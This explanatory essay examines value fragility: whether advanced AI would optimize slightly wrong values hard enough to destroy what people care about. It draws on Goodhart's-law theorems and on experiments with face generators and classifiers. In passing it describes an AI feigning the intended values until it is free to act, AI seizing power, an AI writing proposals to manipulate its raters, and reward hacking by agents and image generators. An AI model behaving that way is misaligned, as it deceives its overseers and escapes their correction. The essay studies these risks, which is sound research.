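# Whether advanced AI will optimize hard enough to exploit small errors in its values

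## The claim that small errors in values become large ones

Value fragility is the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when agents optimize intensely for them. It supports a familiar argument in AI safety that developers will fail to give a highly capable AI exactly the values people hold, and that the AI will then pursue its own slightly different values so thoroughly that little of what people care about survives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for fragility in 2009. He and his colleague Nate Soares made a wider argument for AI catastrophe in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument from fragility assumes that a capable AI would optimize intensely for its values. Some researchers doubt this, even though they take the risk of wrong values seriously.

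### The basic terms

Suppose a tutoring company wants its pupils to understand mathematics. It cannot observe understanding directly, so it pays each tutor a bonus that rises with the pupils' exam marks. Understanding is the true value, the thing the company cares about. The exam mark is a proxy, an imperfect measure used in place of the true value. The bonus is the reward, the signal that encourages some ways of teaching and discourages others. Each tutor has a policy, a mostly unwritten rule for what to do in each situation, such as when a pupil gets stuck on fractions. An objective is what an agent aims at, and it may differ from the reward. One tutor may aim at the bonus, while another teaches because they like explaining things and earns the bonus as a by-product.

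Optimization pressure is how strongly a selection process favors a high score. If a company hiring a teacher ranks five applicants by their past pupils' marks and picks the top one, it probably gets a good teacher. If it could rank a million applicants, the top one might well be somebody who had obtained the exam papers in advance. Marks are the same flawed proxy for teaching ability in both cases, but a pool of five is unlikely to include someone who has exploited the flaw.

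In machine learning, the policy is usually a neural network that turns a situation into probabilities over possible actions or outputs. Training adjusts the network so that it earns more reward. Optimization pressure can come from training, which selects among possible networks, and from the trained network itself, which may search for high-scoring options when someone uses it.

### Yudkowsky's argument and Carlsmith's definition

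Yudkowsky's 2009 argument was about the whole future, with AI as the main example. He reasoned that valuable things come about because some agent that values them acts to produce them, so if nothing with human values steers events, the future will contain almost nothing of worth. He argued that roughly human values are not enough, because human value has several components and losing even one can ruin the result.

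His central example was boredom. A mind with nearly all human values, but without the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over, would look for the best experience it could find and then replay it forever. In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts two related cases. A mind that does not care about contact with reality might put people into machines that simulate good lives, and a mind that does not care about consciousness might produce a flourishing civilization in which nobody feels anything.

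One objection is that any intelligent mind would tire of repetition. Yudkowsky answered that human boredom is a particular product of evolution. A maximizer, an agent that always picks the option that scores highest by its objective, needs to explore only while exploring is worthwhile, and then does best by repeating the best thing it has found. This is a good answer for maximizers, but it does not cover a mind that chooses in some other way.

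Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the example in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, with the same "best" day recurring forever. They don't consider this outcome plausible, because engineers skilled enough to load everything except novelty into a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would almost surely also be able to stop it from acting before they had finished. They use the example to argue more generally that creatures that share many human desires but lack a crucial one would still produce a catastrophe once they could get exactly what they wanted and could cut people out of the decision.

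Carlsmith stated the claim more precisely in 2024, without mentioning human beings: if any two value systems differ at least slightly, a future that an agent optimizes intensely for one will have quite low value according to the other. On this definition of fragility, an AI with slightly wrong values might find a human-run future nearly as worthless as people would find the AI's. The claim may also apply between people. Carlsmith points to classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups agree on many ordinary questions, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians seek a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians seek an empty one.

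The definition does not hold for every pair of values, as Carlsmith also noted. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be content in a world that a paperclip maximizer had built. A person who cares mainly about preventing suffering would have little objection to a lifeless universe. And if an agent gives some weight to another's values, its optimization also promotes those values to some degree.

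Carlsmith tentatively explains why similar values might favor very different outcomes. Two sets of values can be correlated across a limited range of options, so that what scores well on one tends to score well on the other. Extreme optimization searches a much larger range, where the correlation may break down. If it breaks down completely, a top score on the wrong values carries no information about the right ones, and the expected result is about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not consider this an airtight proof, since it leaves open when and why the correlation fails.

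### The argument as three premises

Put together, the argument from fragility to catastrophe has this form:

1. The values that an advanced AI learns will be slightly wrong.
2. Slightly wrong values, under intense optimization, lead to outcomes that are nearly worthless to people.
3. Advanced AI will optimize that intensely.

In his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith finds a closely related argument in the background of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His reconstruction also includes the claim that a superintelligent AI will be in a position to take over the world. But how much power an AI has is a separate question from how hard it optimizes. An AI might control a great deal without pushing any objective very far, or it might push one objective to the limit within a single company's accounts.

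In 2024, Carlsmith used the term "real-world extreme optimization" for the claim that sophisticated agents with mature technology will optimize as intensely as value fragility requires. If this claim and value fragility are both true, developers must get an AI's values almost exactly right before it gains the power to act on them unchecked. If the claim is false, an AI with somewhat wrong values could still behave in ways that people find acceptable, though one with badly wrong values could be dangerous even without extreme optimization.

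### What counts as a small error

Writers on fragility use "slightly wrong" to mean two different things. One is that a whole component of value is missing, as in the boredom example. The other is that a component is present but slightly altered, for example because a weight is a little too high or the boundary of a concept is in a slightly different place. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky makes a claim about this second kind of error. He imagines someone starting with an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and mutating it, and he expects the value of what the corresponding AI creates to fall rapidly.

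The supplement to the book gives an example closer to this second kind. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI has picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and list ways that preference could go astray. The AI might count nearly all life forms equally as people, in which case it would build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might grant any wish, including the first one anyone makes for humanity's destruction. They offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions. How small the errors are is debatable, since an AI that counts a nematode as a person draws the boundary of personhood far from where most people would.

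Evidence about leaving a value out entirely does not settle what happens when a value is slightly wrong. Katja Grace, a researcher who has questioned the fragility argument, observed that its standard examples leave something out entirely. She suspects that values learned from data would go wrong in milder ways, much as a model that has learned to draw faces seldom leaves out the nostrils. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity could in principle build an AI that aims at whatever people are trying to do, so engineers would not have to write down every human desire with its exact weight. But they expect that aim to be a narrow target, and they think that barely missing it would probably be catastrophic.

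How much optimization it takes to turn an error in values into a disaster depends on the size of the error. Carlsmith illustrated this with two cases. The first is the usual picture of a misaligned AI, the paperclip maximizer, which values only the number of paperclips. Even mild pursuit of paperclips creates very little that people value, and mild pursuit of human values creates very few paperclips, so the two diverge without any extreme search. But paperclips and human values differ greatly, so the case provides little evidence about whether small errors become large ones.

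Suppose an AI tries to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", a common description of what developers want from an assistant, but has slightly odd concepts of all three. Asked to summarize a report or fix a program, it would mostly do what an assistant with the correct concepts would do, because training fitted its concepts to familiar requests like these. It would reach options where its concepts and the correct ones lead to different actions only through some further process, such as a powerful search for the option that scores highest on its odd concepts. The closer its concepts are to the correct ones, the further the search must go to find such options.

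Carlsmith quotes an analogy for this from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. Past that point, the lines diverge, with the Red Line going to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, far from each other. Alexander suggests that moral systems similarly agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, and disagree only in strange cases. The analogy supports the fragility claim if an AI pursues its values far into strange cases, but it also implies that small differences in values are safe in familiar ones. Nobody has worked out how far is too far for a given difference in values, and Carlsmith treats the question as open.

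### Intelligence and intensity

In the standard form of the argument, a superintelligence with any values at all will push the world as far as possible in their direction. Carlsmith suspects that this leaves out a way in which agents can differ. The paperclip maximizer is imagined with several features that are unrelated to intelligence. It cares only about outcomes, not about how it acts. It wants each additional unit of matter as much as the last, and it cares equally about all places and all future times. An AI could be just as intelligent and lack any of these features. For example, an AI that got 99 percent of the value available to it from a modest amount of resources would have much less to gain from taking the rest.

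In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish being smart from "going hard". They accept that lazy people are in one sense very safe to be around. But they claim that great intelligence combined with restraint is difficult to build and unlikely to last, because a planning mind that keeps pushing the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes a little and then stops. They add that a more capable agent achieves more with the same effort, so a lazy superintelligence might still change the world a great deal. Fragility depends on how extreme the outcomes are, and an agent may reach extreme outcomes with little effort.

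The dispute is over which kind of agent advanced AI will resemble, and the tutoring company can illustrate four kinds. A maximizing tutor considers every plan that might raise marks and carries out the one with the highest expected result, even if that means stealing exam papers. A regularized tutor also wants high marks but counts departures from normal teaching against a plan, so it chooses a very unusual plan only if the expected gain is large. A satisficing tutor sets a threshold, say a class average of 70 percent, and accepts any plan that meets it. A habit-driven tutor responds to a stuck pupil in the way that past bonuses have reinforced, without comparing plans. All four might be equally intelligent and care about the same flawed proxy, yet they would expose its flaws to very different degrees.

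Yudkowsky and Soares expect sufficiently capable AIs to behave like the first tutor, at least in their effects. Their argument doesn't require an AI with a single obsessive goal. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues that a mind with many preferences is insatiable as a whole if even one of them can never be fully met. They also don't expect a threshold to hold, and write in *Can we just make it lazy?* that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium".

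Grace leans the other way, doubting that errors in learned values would be large enough to lose nearly everything, or that AI would take control too suddenly for people to correct it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that an agent can hold a value without searching for whatever scores highest on some measure of it. Beren Millidge, who works on machine learning and neuroscience, emphasizes that current neural networks mostly apply responses they have already learned and do comparatively little searching when making a decision.

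Carlsmith stands between the two camps. He grants that an AI with long-term goals that are not exactly right would create a roughly valueless world if it optimized for them hard enough. He also thinks that if current training methods produced long-term goals, they would probably produce goals like these. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI. They could aim for one that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, and he thinks this kind of safety tolerates more error. Suppose an AI refuses to lie because of a concept slightly different from honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". The difference leads to catastrophe only if the AI meets a situation where the two concepts diverge and then does something dangerous. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that this approach might work, but he shares their alarm at the prospect of having to rely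 on it with AIs smarter than people.

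## When selecting hard on a flawed measure destroys value

A simple model shows when strong selection on a flawed measure does harm. Each option has a true value V, but the selector sees only a proxy score, U = V + E, where E is an error. The error is independent of V, so knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The selector looks at n options and takes the one with the highest U. A larger n means more optimization pressure. For the tutoring company, the options are job applicants, V is how well each applicant teaches, and U is their past pupils' marks. V is scaled so that an applicant picked at random has an expected V of zero.

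### Normal errors

Suppose that V and E both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among 1,000 options, the highest U will be about 4.6. A score that high usually requires both a good true value and a lucky error. Because V and E vary equally, half the apparent gain is real, and the winner's V is about 2.3. A company that expected a teacher as good as the score would be disappointed, but it would still have hired someone better than about 99 percent of teachers.

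When V and E are both normal, the share of the gain that is real equals the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances. This share does not depend on n, so V keeps rising as the selector looks at more options. It averages about 1.1 for the best of 10, 2.3 for the best of 1,000 and 3.4 for the best of a million. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the share is 1/1.01, or about 99 percent. If errors in an AI's values always behaved like this, the argument from fragility would fail, because harder optimization of slightly wrong values would always produce more of what people care about.

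### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that its extreme values are rare but fall off more slowly than exponentially. Suppose that the error exceeds any level x above 0.1 with probability (0.1/x)³. Its standard deviation is about 0.09, slightly less than that of the small normal error. (It averages 0.15 instead of zero, but adding a constant to every score does not change which option wins.)

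This error is far more likely than a normal one to take extreme values. About one error in a million exceeds 10, while a standard normal V exceeds 10 only about once in 10²³ options. In a pool of a million options, the best true value is likely to be near 4.9, but about eight options will have errors above 5. The highest-scoring option usually has a huge error, and since the error is independent of V, that option's true value is likely to be close to average.

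| Number of options | Winner's V, normal error (s.d. 1) | Winner's V, normal error (s.d. 0.1) | Winner's V, heavy-tailed error (s.d. 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | about 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 3.2 | about 3 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 4.8 | about 0.4 |
| 1 billion | 4.3 | 6.1 | about 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, selection helps at first, but then almost all of the gain disappears. Making every error ten times smaller only delays this, because errors of a given size still turn up when there are a thousand times as many options. So the result depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as the size of the errors. It also depends on the amount of search, since the same heavy-tailed error removes very little of the gain among 1,000 options.

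### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

These are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. A popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

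- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for a favorable error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches options unlike the ones in which people first saw the proxy track the goal. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits.
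- **Causal:** someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades by altering the records.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The normal and heavy-tailed cases above are both regressional. In both, the error has the same distribution whatever the true value, and selection favors options with large errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, because a selector can use probability theory to discount the scores. In the heavy-tailed case, a selector who knew the distributions could pass over suspiciously high scores and choose a moderately high one.

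The argument from fragility relies more on extremal failure. Carlsmith explained fragility by saying that two sets of values may agree over a limited range of options but differ beyond it. *Embedded Agency* similarly argues that typical outputs avoid extremal failure, while "optimizing too hard" leaves the typical range. This kind of failure is also harder to anticipate, because the evidence available beforehand comes from the range where the proxy works.

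### Thomas and Kwa's theorems

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa prove general versions of the normal and heavy-tailed results in *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (2023). They model optimization as keeping only the options whose U exceeds a threshold, and work out what happens to the average V of those options as the threshold rises without limit. Both theorems assume that V and E are independent.

If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as it does for a normal or bounded error, and V has no upper limit, then the average V also rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V falls back to what it was before any selection. Here "heavy-tailed" means subexponential, which is a slightly stronger condition than the usual one, and "sufficiently lighter" means that the ratio of the error's tail to V's tail grows faster than linearly.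 If both are heavy-tailed but V has the heavier tail by the same margin, selection raises V and barely raises the error.

The reason is how quickly higher values of V and E become rare. Fewer than 1 percent of standard normal values above 4 are also above 5, so a normal variable very rarely supplies a high total on its own. A high U most likely comes from a moderately high V and a moderately high E. With heavy tails, the higher a value already is, the more likely it is to be at least one unit higher. A high U then most likely comes almost entirely from either V or E, usually the one with the heavier tail.

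Thomas and Kwa apply this to a plan for safety research in which an AI generates many proposals and people rate them. If raters occasionally make enormous mistakes, and excellent proposals are much rarer than such mistakes, the top-rated proposal may be no better than a random one. They don't know how heavy the tail of true quality is, so they recommend making the raters' errors light-tailed to be safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to training that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point.

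In these theorems, "catastrophic" means only that selection achieves nothing. A commenter on *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?* objected that this is not very bad, since it leaves things where they began. The reply was that the word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that a very capable system acting at random might do irreversible damage, so a return to the average could still be a disaster. But under independence, selecting for a high U can never make the expected V worse than average, so an outcome much worse than no selection requires a different kind of error.

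### When the error depends on the true value

Thomas and Kwa call independence a "really strong" assumption and do not expect it to hold in practice. Elaborate plans, for example, are likely to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. One critic of the post pointed out that smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of lifeless replicas of smiling people. Similarly, an expert can usually judge a proposal well, but might misjudge one that an AI had written to manipulate them. In both cases, the error depends on the kind of option the search reaches.

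If the errors aren't independent of true value, hard selection can be much worse than random choice, even if the errors average zero at every level of true value. Suppose that good options get accurate scores but bad ones get very uncertain scores. An option with a true value of −10, for example, scores either 100 or −120 with equal probability, so its average score is correct. But if options with a true value of 100 are far rarer than options with a true value of −10, most options that score 100 will be bad. If even worse options can score even higher in the same way, raising the threshold will keep lowering the expected V.

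Light tails do not guarantee success either. Another commenter on *When is Goodhart Catastrophic?* imagined a standard normal V with a normal error that is large when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Every exceptionally good option then gets a perfectly accurate score, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling options with large errors. The winner's V therefore levels off near 1, although the commenter thought it would fall back to zero. If the error were equally large for all options, the winner's V would rise without limit, so scoring the best options more accurately makes the result of hard selection worse here.

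El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. The claim that AI would leave a nearly worthless world is true only if something like the strong form applies.

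### Omitted features and shared resources

In Yudkowsky's boredom example, a whole component of value is missing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes this kind of error in a model without random noise. People in the model care about several features of the world, and more of any feature is always better. A robot gradually changes the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of those features. All the features draw on a shared budget, and each has a lower bound.

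They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy and get a higher score. It would do this even with no hostility toward the omitted features.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system optimizes only the first two. In their simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. It eventually falls that far whichever two of the four features the system optimizes.

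Driving omitted features to their lower bounds does not always reduce total value, since the gains in other features might be larger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of value, the feasible states with at least that much value must form a closed and bounded set, so that no feature can grow or shrink forever while total value stays above that level. If this condition holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any chosen level.

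A critic in the discussion of Thomas and Kwa's post found the result unsurprising, because a model in which improving a feature always requires giving something up leaves out cases where improving one thing also improves another. Better health, for example, may make people both happier and more productive. Features the measure omits might then do well for a while as a by-product.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth raises two other problems. First, the guarantee depends on how low the omitted features can go. In his example, total value is happiness plus beauty, beauty cannot fall below zero, and the budget allows any combination in which 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than the total of 6 it would have had if it started with three units of each, but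 slightly better than the total of 4 from starting with two units of each. Second, Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although optimizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two conditions in its place. The first, Minimal Balance, requires that every best possible state keep at least one omitted feature above its minimum. If this holds, optimizing the proxy cannot lead to a best state, although it might still improve on the present. The second, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that any state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. If this holds, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. In Neth's example, a university department that maximizes its number of publications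 might gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all.

Actual Balance is plausible for many things people value, and unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, it can hold even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. But all of these theorems describe the end point of optimization, not how quickly an agent reaches it, so an agent that stops early might do only good. Neth considers stopping as soon as true value starts to fall, but points out that someone would have to notice the fall, which may come late or affect things nobody can measure.

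### How close the proxy must be

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by testing an AI's values before deploying it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider how strict such a test would have to be. They suppose that people and the AI each rate every possible state of the world from 0 to 1, and that the AI passes if its ratings differ from people's in at most a certain fraction of states. They call the AI's values catastrophic if unlimited optimization for them, by any method, reduces the expected human rating to the lowest available.

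If people give no state a perfect 1, catastrophic values can pass any test that allows disagreement about even one state, because the AI need only rate the worst state above all the others. If people do rate some states as perfect, the AI must also rate each of those states lower than people do, or the worst state could at best tie with them. So if people rate m of the N states as perfect, catastrophic values can pass when the test allows disagreement about a fraction of states that is at least (m + 1)/N, as long as people's ratings take at least three different values.

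In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations. People rate these 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. The AI gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash 1. All four combinations start out equally likely. Optimization multiplies each one's probability by *e* raised to the power *kg*, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *g* is the AI's rating and *k* is the strength of optimization. With the AI's ratings unchanged, the chance of a crash rises from 25 percent to only 31 percent when *k* is 1, but to about 70 percent when *k* is 10 and almost 100 percent when *k* is 100.

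Cross and colleagues also prove that in a continuous world, limiting how often the AI disagrees with people can't rule out catastrophic values, however strict the limit, even if the test ignores small disagreements. They conclude that relying on training alone is dangerous, and favor designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options. But the theorems show only that catastrophic values could pass the test, such as those of an AI that agrees with people about everything except whether trains should crash. They don't show that training is likely to produce such strange values.

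The error in the railway example is small in that it affects only one state in four, but in that state it is almost as large as possible. If the AI's rating were within 0.05 of people's rating in every state, the AI's favorite state could be at most 0.1 worse than the best one by human standards, however hard it optimized, because it could overrate its favorite by at most 0.05 and underrate the best state by at most 0.05. But nobody can check every state, and a single large error in an unchecked one would break the guarantee.

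This matters when an AI values everything that people value but gives the components slightly wrong weights. Cross and colleagues show that wrong weights can also be disastrous. A restaurant AI that cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible. But their result allows the weights to be wrong by any amount. If the weights are only slightly wrong and each component has a limited range, the AI's ratings are close to people's in every state, and the loss is small even under unlimited optimization. Slightly wrong weights can therefore cause large losses only if components can grow without limit or the errors are larger in unfamiliar states.

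### Whether training always leaves an error

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should expect the harmful case by default. It starts from the claim that training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective. A network of limited size cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, a finite set of examples does not fully represent the situations the model will meet, and training stops before it finds the best fit. The objective is also a proxy, because nobody can write down everything people want.

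Few researchers would dispute that some error remains, but the argument also needs a claim about how the error is distributed, because the normal case shows that an error can remain forever and do little harm. Maier and colleagues draw on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work and related results to argue that the outcome depends mainly on whether the error has a heavier tail than the true goal. They think it plausibly does for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and the error can grow in any of the many directions that the training objective leaves open. They also argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm, and they call for limiting it, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of models.

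Their claim about the tail is a reason for caution, but it is not based on a measurement. They give examples of systems that exploited flawed objectives, including a boat-racing agent that went in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. These cases show that large errors exist and that optimization can find them, but not how common such errors are among the options a more capable system would consider. Developers also cannot assume that the errors are harmless, because measuring the tail directly would require an exact statement of human goals, which developers lack.

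## Generated faces: typical samples and maximal scores

It is easier to judge whether a computer-generated face looks human than whether an AI has learned human values, which nobody can state exactly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) used face generators to argue that the errors in learned values may be small enough to tolerate. Nate Soares replied that a network might learn what faces look like and still fail when asked for the most face-like image possible. They disagree more about how an AI would use what it has learned than about what networks can learn.

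### Grace's argument from faces

Grace thinks Yudkowsky's boredom example shows only that removing a whole component of value destroys the value, which implies little about smaller errors. Removing a whole component also ruins a face, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a normal human face. If this kind of fragility made a concept too hard for a machine to learn, neural networks should be bad at drawing faces, but they draw them well.

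Grace looked at This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows computer-generated portraits, and found that almost none of the faces had anything obviously wrong with their anatomy. She reproduced eight without picking the best. She once saw a face made of "neon green goo", but she guessed that developers could make such failures quite rare if they cared to.

Grace thinks this is because different methods produce different mistakes. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values may forget boredom. A network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors spread over many details. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky made his argument, and that people kept the conclusion after the methods changed. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as networks have learned faces might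 carry them out better than she does.

Grace also argues that an AI's values need not match anyone's exactly. People's values differ even after careful thought, and the same person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than a future where other people made the decisions. She says she can't describe a slight change to human values that would be catastrophic, and she doubts that an AI would cause disaster by having a slightly different concept of justice or valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy.

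Grace acknowledges that her argument fails if training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on others, which could be almost anything. Normal-looking faces are no evidence against this, since a face generator has no goals to hide. Her argument therefore applies only to systems that actually learn the intended values from examples, though imperfectly.

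### Soares's reply and three different requests

Soares answered on Twitter with a list of brief objections, including "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he had taken Grace to mean that AIs can work out what a face is. He accepted this, but claimed that if someone asks for the most face-like thing possible, the result does not look much like a human face. Among his other objections, he questioned whether developers could aim an AI at a human concept once it had learned one.

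In the online discussion that followed, people disagreed about what "the most face-like thing possible" meant. Someone with a trained network might want any of these:

- **A typical sample:** an output of the kind that random sampling from the network usually gives.
- **The most probable output:** the single output to which the network gives the highest probability.
- **The highest-scoring output:** the one that gets the highest score from a detector, such as a network that rates how clearly an image shows a face.

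A typical sample can be very different from the one that scores highest. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. A typical sequence has about 600 heads. The most probable single sequence is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have about 600 heads that nobody will ever see the all-heads one. If a detector gives a point for every change between heads and tails, the highest-scoring sequences alternate perfectly, and these are neither typical nor the most probable.

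Grace's evidence consists of typical samples. Soares was asking about the highest-scoring output. The first reply to him tested the most probable one.

### The most probable face

The website Grace used ran StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). During training, a generator network turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. A discriminator network scores how much an image looks like a real photograph, and the generator learns to produce images that score well.

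StyleGAN's latent vector has 512 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The square of each number averages 1, so the squares add up to about 512, and the vector usually lies about √512, or 22.6, from the centre. Nearly all samples lie at distances between 20.5 and 24.7. Yet the distribution is densest at the centre, where every number is zero and the density is about 10¹¹¹ times that at a distance of 22.6. Samples almost never land near the centre because the region there has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at distance *r* grows as *r*⁵¹¹, which outweighs the falling density until *r* reaches about 22.6.

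One commenter thought Soares's request was confused, and said that a machine learning researcher would naturally take it to mean the densest point in the latent space. The commenter set all 512 input numbers to zero in StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN, and got a normal human face. This was an informal test of one model, but it shows that an input far outside the usual range can still produce a normal face.

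Another participant objected that the densest point should be found among images, not latent vectors. The densest latent vector may not produce the densest image, because a generator stretches some regions of the latent space and squeezes others. For example, if *Z* has a standard normal distribution and *X* is *e* raised to the power *Z*, then *Z* is densest at 0, where *X* equals 1, but *X* is densest at about 0.37. The participant expected the most probable image to look like a normal face too, and suggested checking with a generator that can run in reverse, from an image back to its latent vector.

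Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg ran a closely related test in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024). Diffusion models produce an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, and an ordinary sampler adds a little fresh randomness at each step. They ran an ordinary sampler part of the way, then removed the remaining noise without adding more, which steers the result toward images of higher probability density. Using a model that generates small photographs, they compared the results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and none of those samples had a higher density.

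The high-density images were mostly blank if a lot of noise remained at the switch, cartoon-like if a moderate amount remained, and blurry if little did. The training data contained no cartoons. In a separate test on real photographs of faces, blurring a photograph always raised the density that a model gave it, and stronger blurring raised it more. Density also had a 97 percent correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by its compressed file size, although the deliberately blurred photographs in that sample probably strengthened the correlation.

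The method finds the exact peak only for simple distributions, so even more probable images may exist. But the results go against the expectation that the most probable image would look normal. They also differ from what Soares had in mind, since a blurred face is dull and still recognizably a face. Much like 1,000 heads in a row, a plain image is probable because each part is easy to predict, whereas a detailed photograph is one of an enormous number of equally detailed alternatives.

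Text behaves similarly. A participant who defended Soares pointed out that the most probable essay is a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) also found that language models trained to give high probability to human text produce bland, repetitive text when a program searches for their most probable output. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) suggests that people do not write that way because they use language to convey information efficiently but robustly. The sentences they typically use should therefore carry information at a certain rate, and a highly predictable sentence carries too little.

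### The highest-scoring image

The same participant argued that none of this was relevant to an AI that pursues a goal. Someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest on their measure of quality, not the most probable one. The equivalent for faces is to search all possible images for the one that a detector rates as most clearly a face.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had done this with other categories years earlier, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They took networks that were good at classifying photographs or handwritten digits and searched for images that the networks would confidently place in a category. One method mutated images and kept the higher-scoring ones. Another, gradient ascent, calculated how each pixel affected the score and adjusted the pixels to raise it. Both methods found images that people could not recognize but that the networks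 classified with 99.99 percent confidence. One network classified an image that looked like television static as a lion with almost complete confidence.

The static is related to adversarial examples, which the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes as specially prepared inputs that look ordinary to people but that a network classifies very differently. The essay traces this weakness to the same feature that makes networks trainable. Training calculates how small changes to the network would affect its score, and an attacker can do the same calculation for small changes to the image.

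But searching for high-scoring images does not always give poor results. In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used a classifier trained on images altered to fool it. When they adjusted images to raise its score for a category, they got recognizable pictures of that category. They restricted the search by limiting how far each image could move from its starting point. Still, the same kind of search gives static with another classifier, so the outcome depends on how the classifier behaves on images unlike real photographs.

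Both experiments used classifiers that are now old, and neither maximized a face detector. In the discussion of Grace's essay, several people predicted that maximizing the discriminator from a face-generating GAN would produce a horrifying result, but no one reported doing it. Soares's claim about faces was therefore a plausible extrapolation from other categories.

A strange result would not prove that the detector had failed to learn the concept. One commenter guessed that an image designed to excite a particular person's face-detecting brain circuits as much as possible would look just as disturbing, yet people know what faces are. A classifier can learn to tell lions from libraries in photographs without learning to give sensible scores to static.

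### Image generators tuned for a reward

More recent work tests a method that falls between drawing samples and searching all possible images. Developers take a generator that already produces good images, score its images with a reward model or an automatic test, and adjust the generator to earn higher scores. The generator still draws samples, but optimization has changed which images are typical. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes a failure in which the scores rise but people judge the images to be worse. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend.

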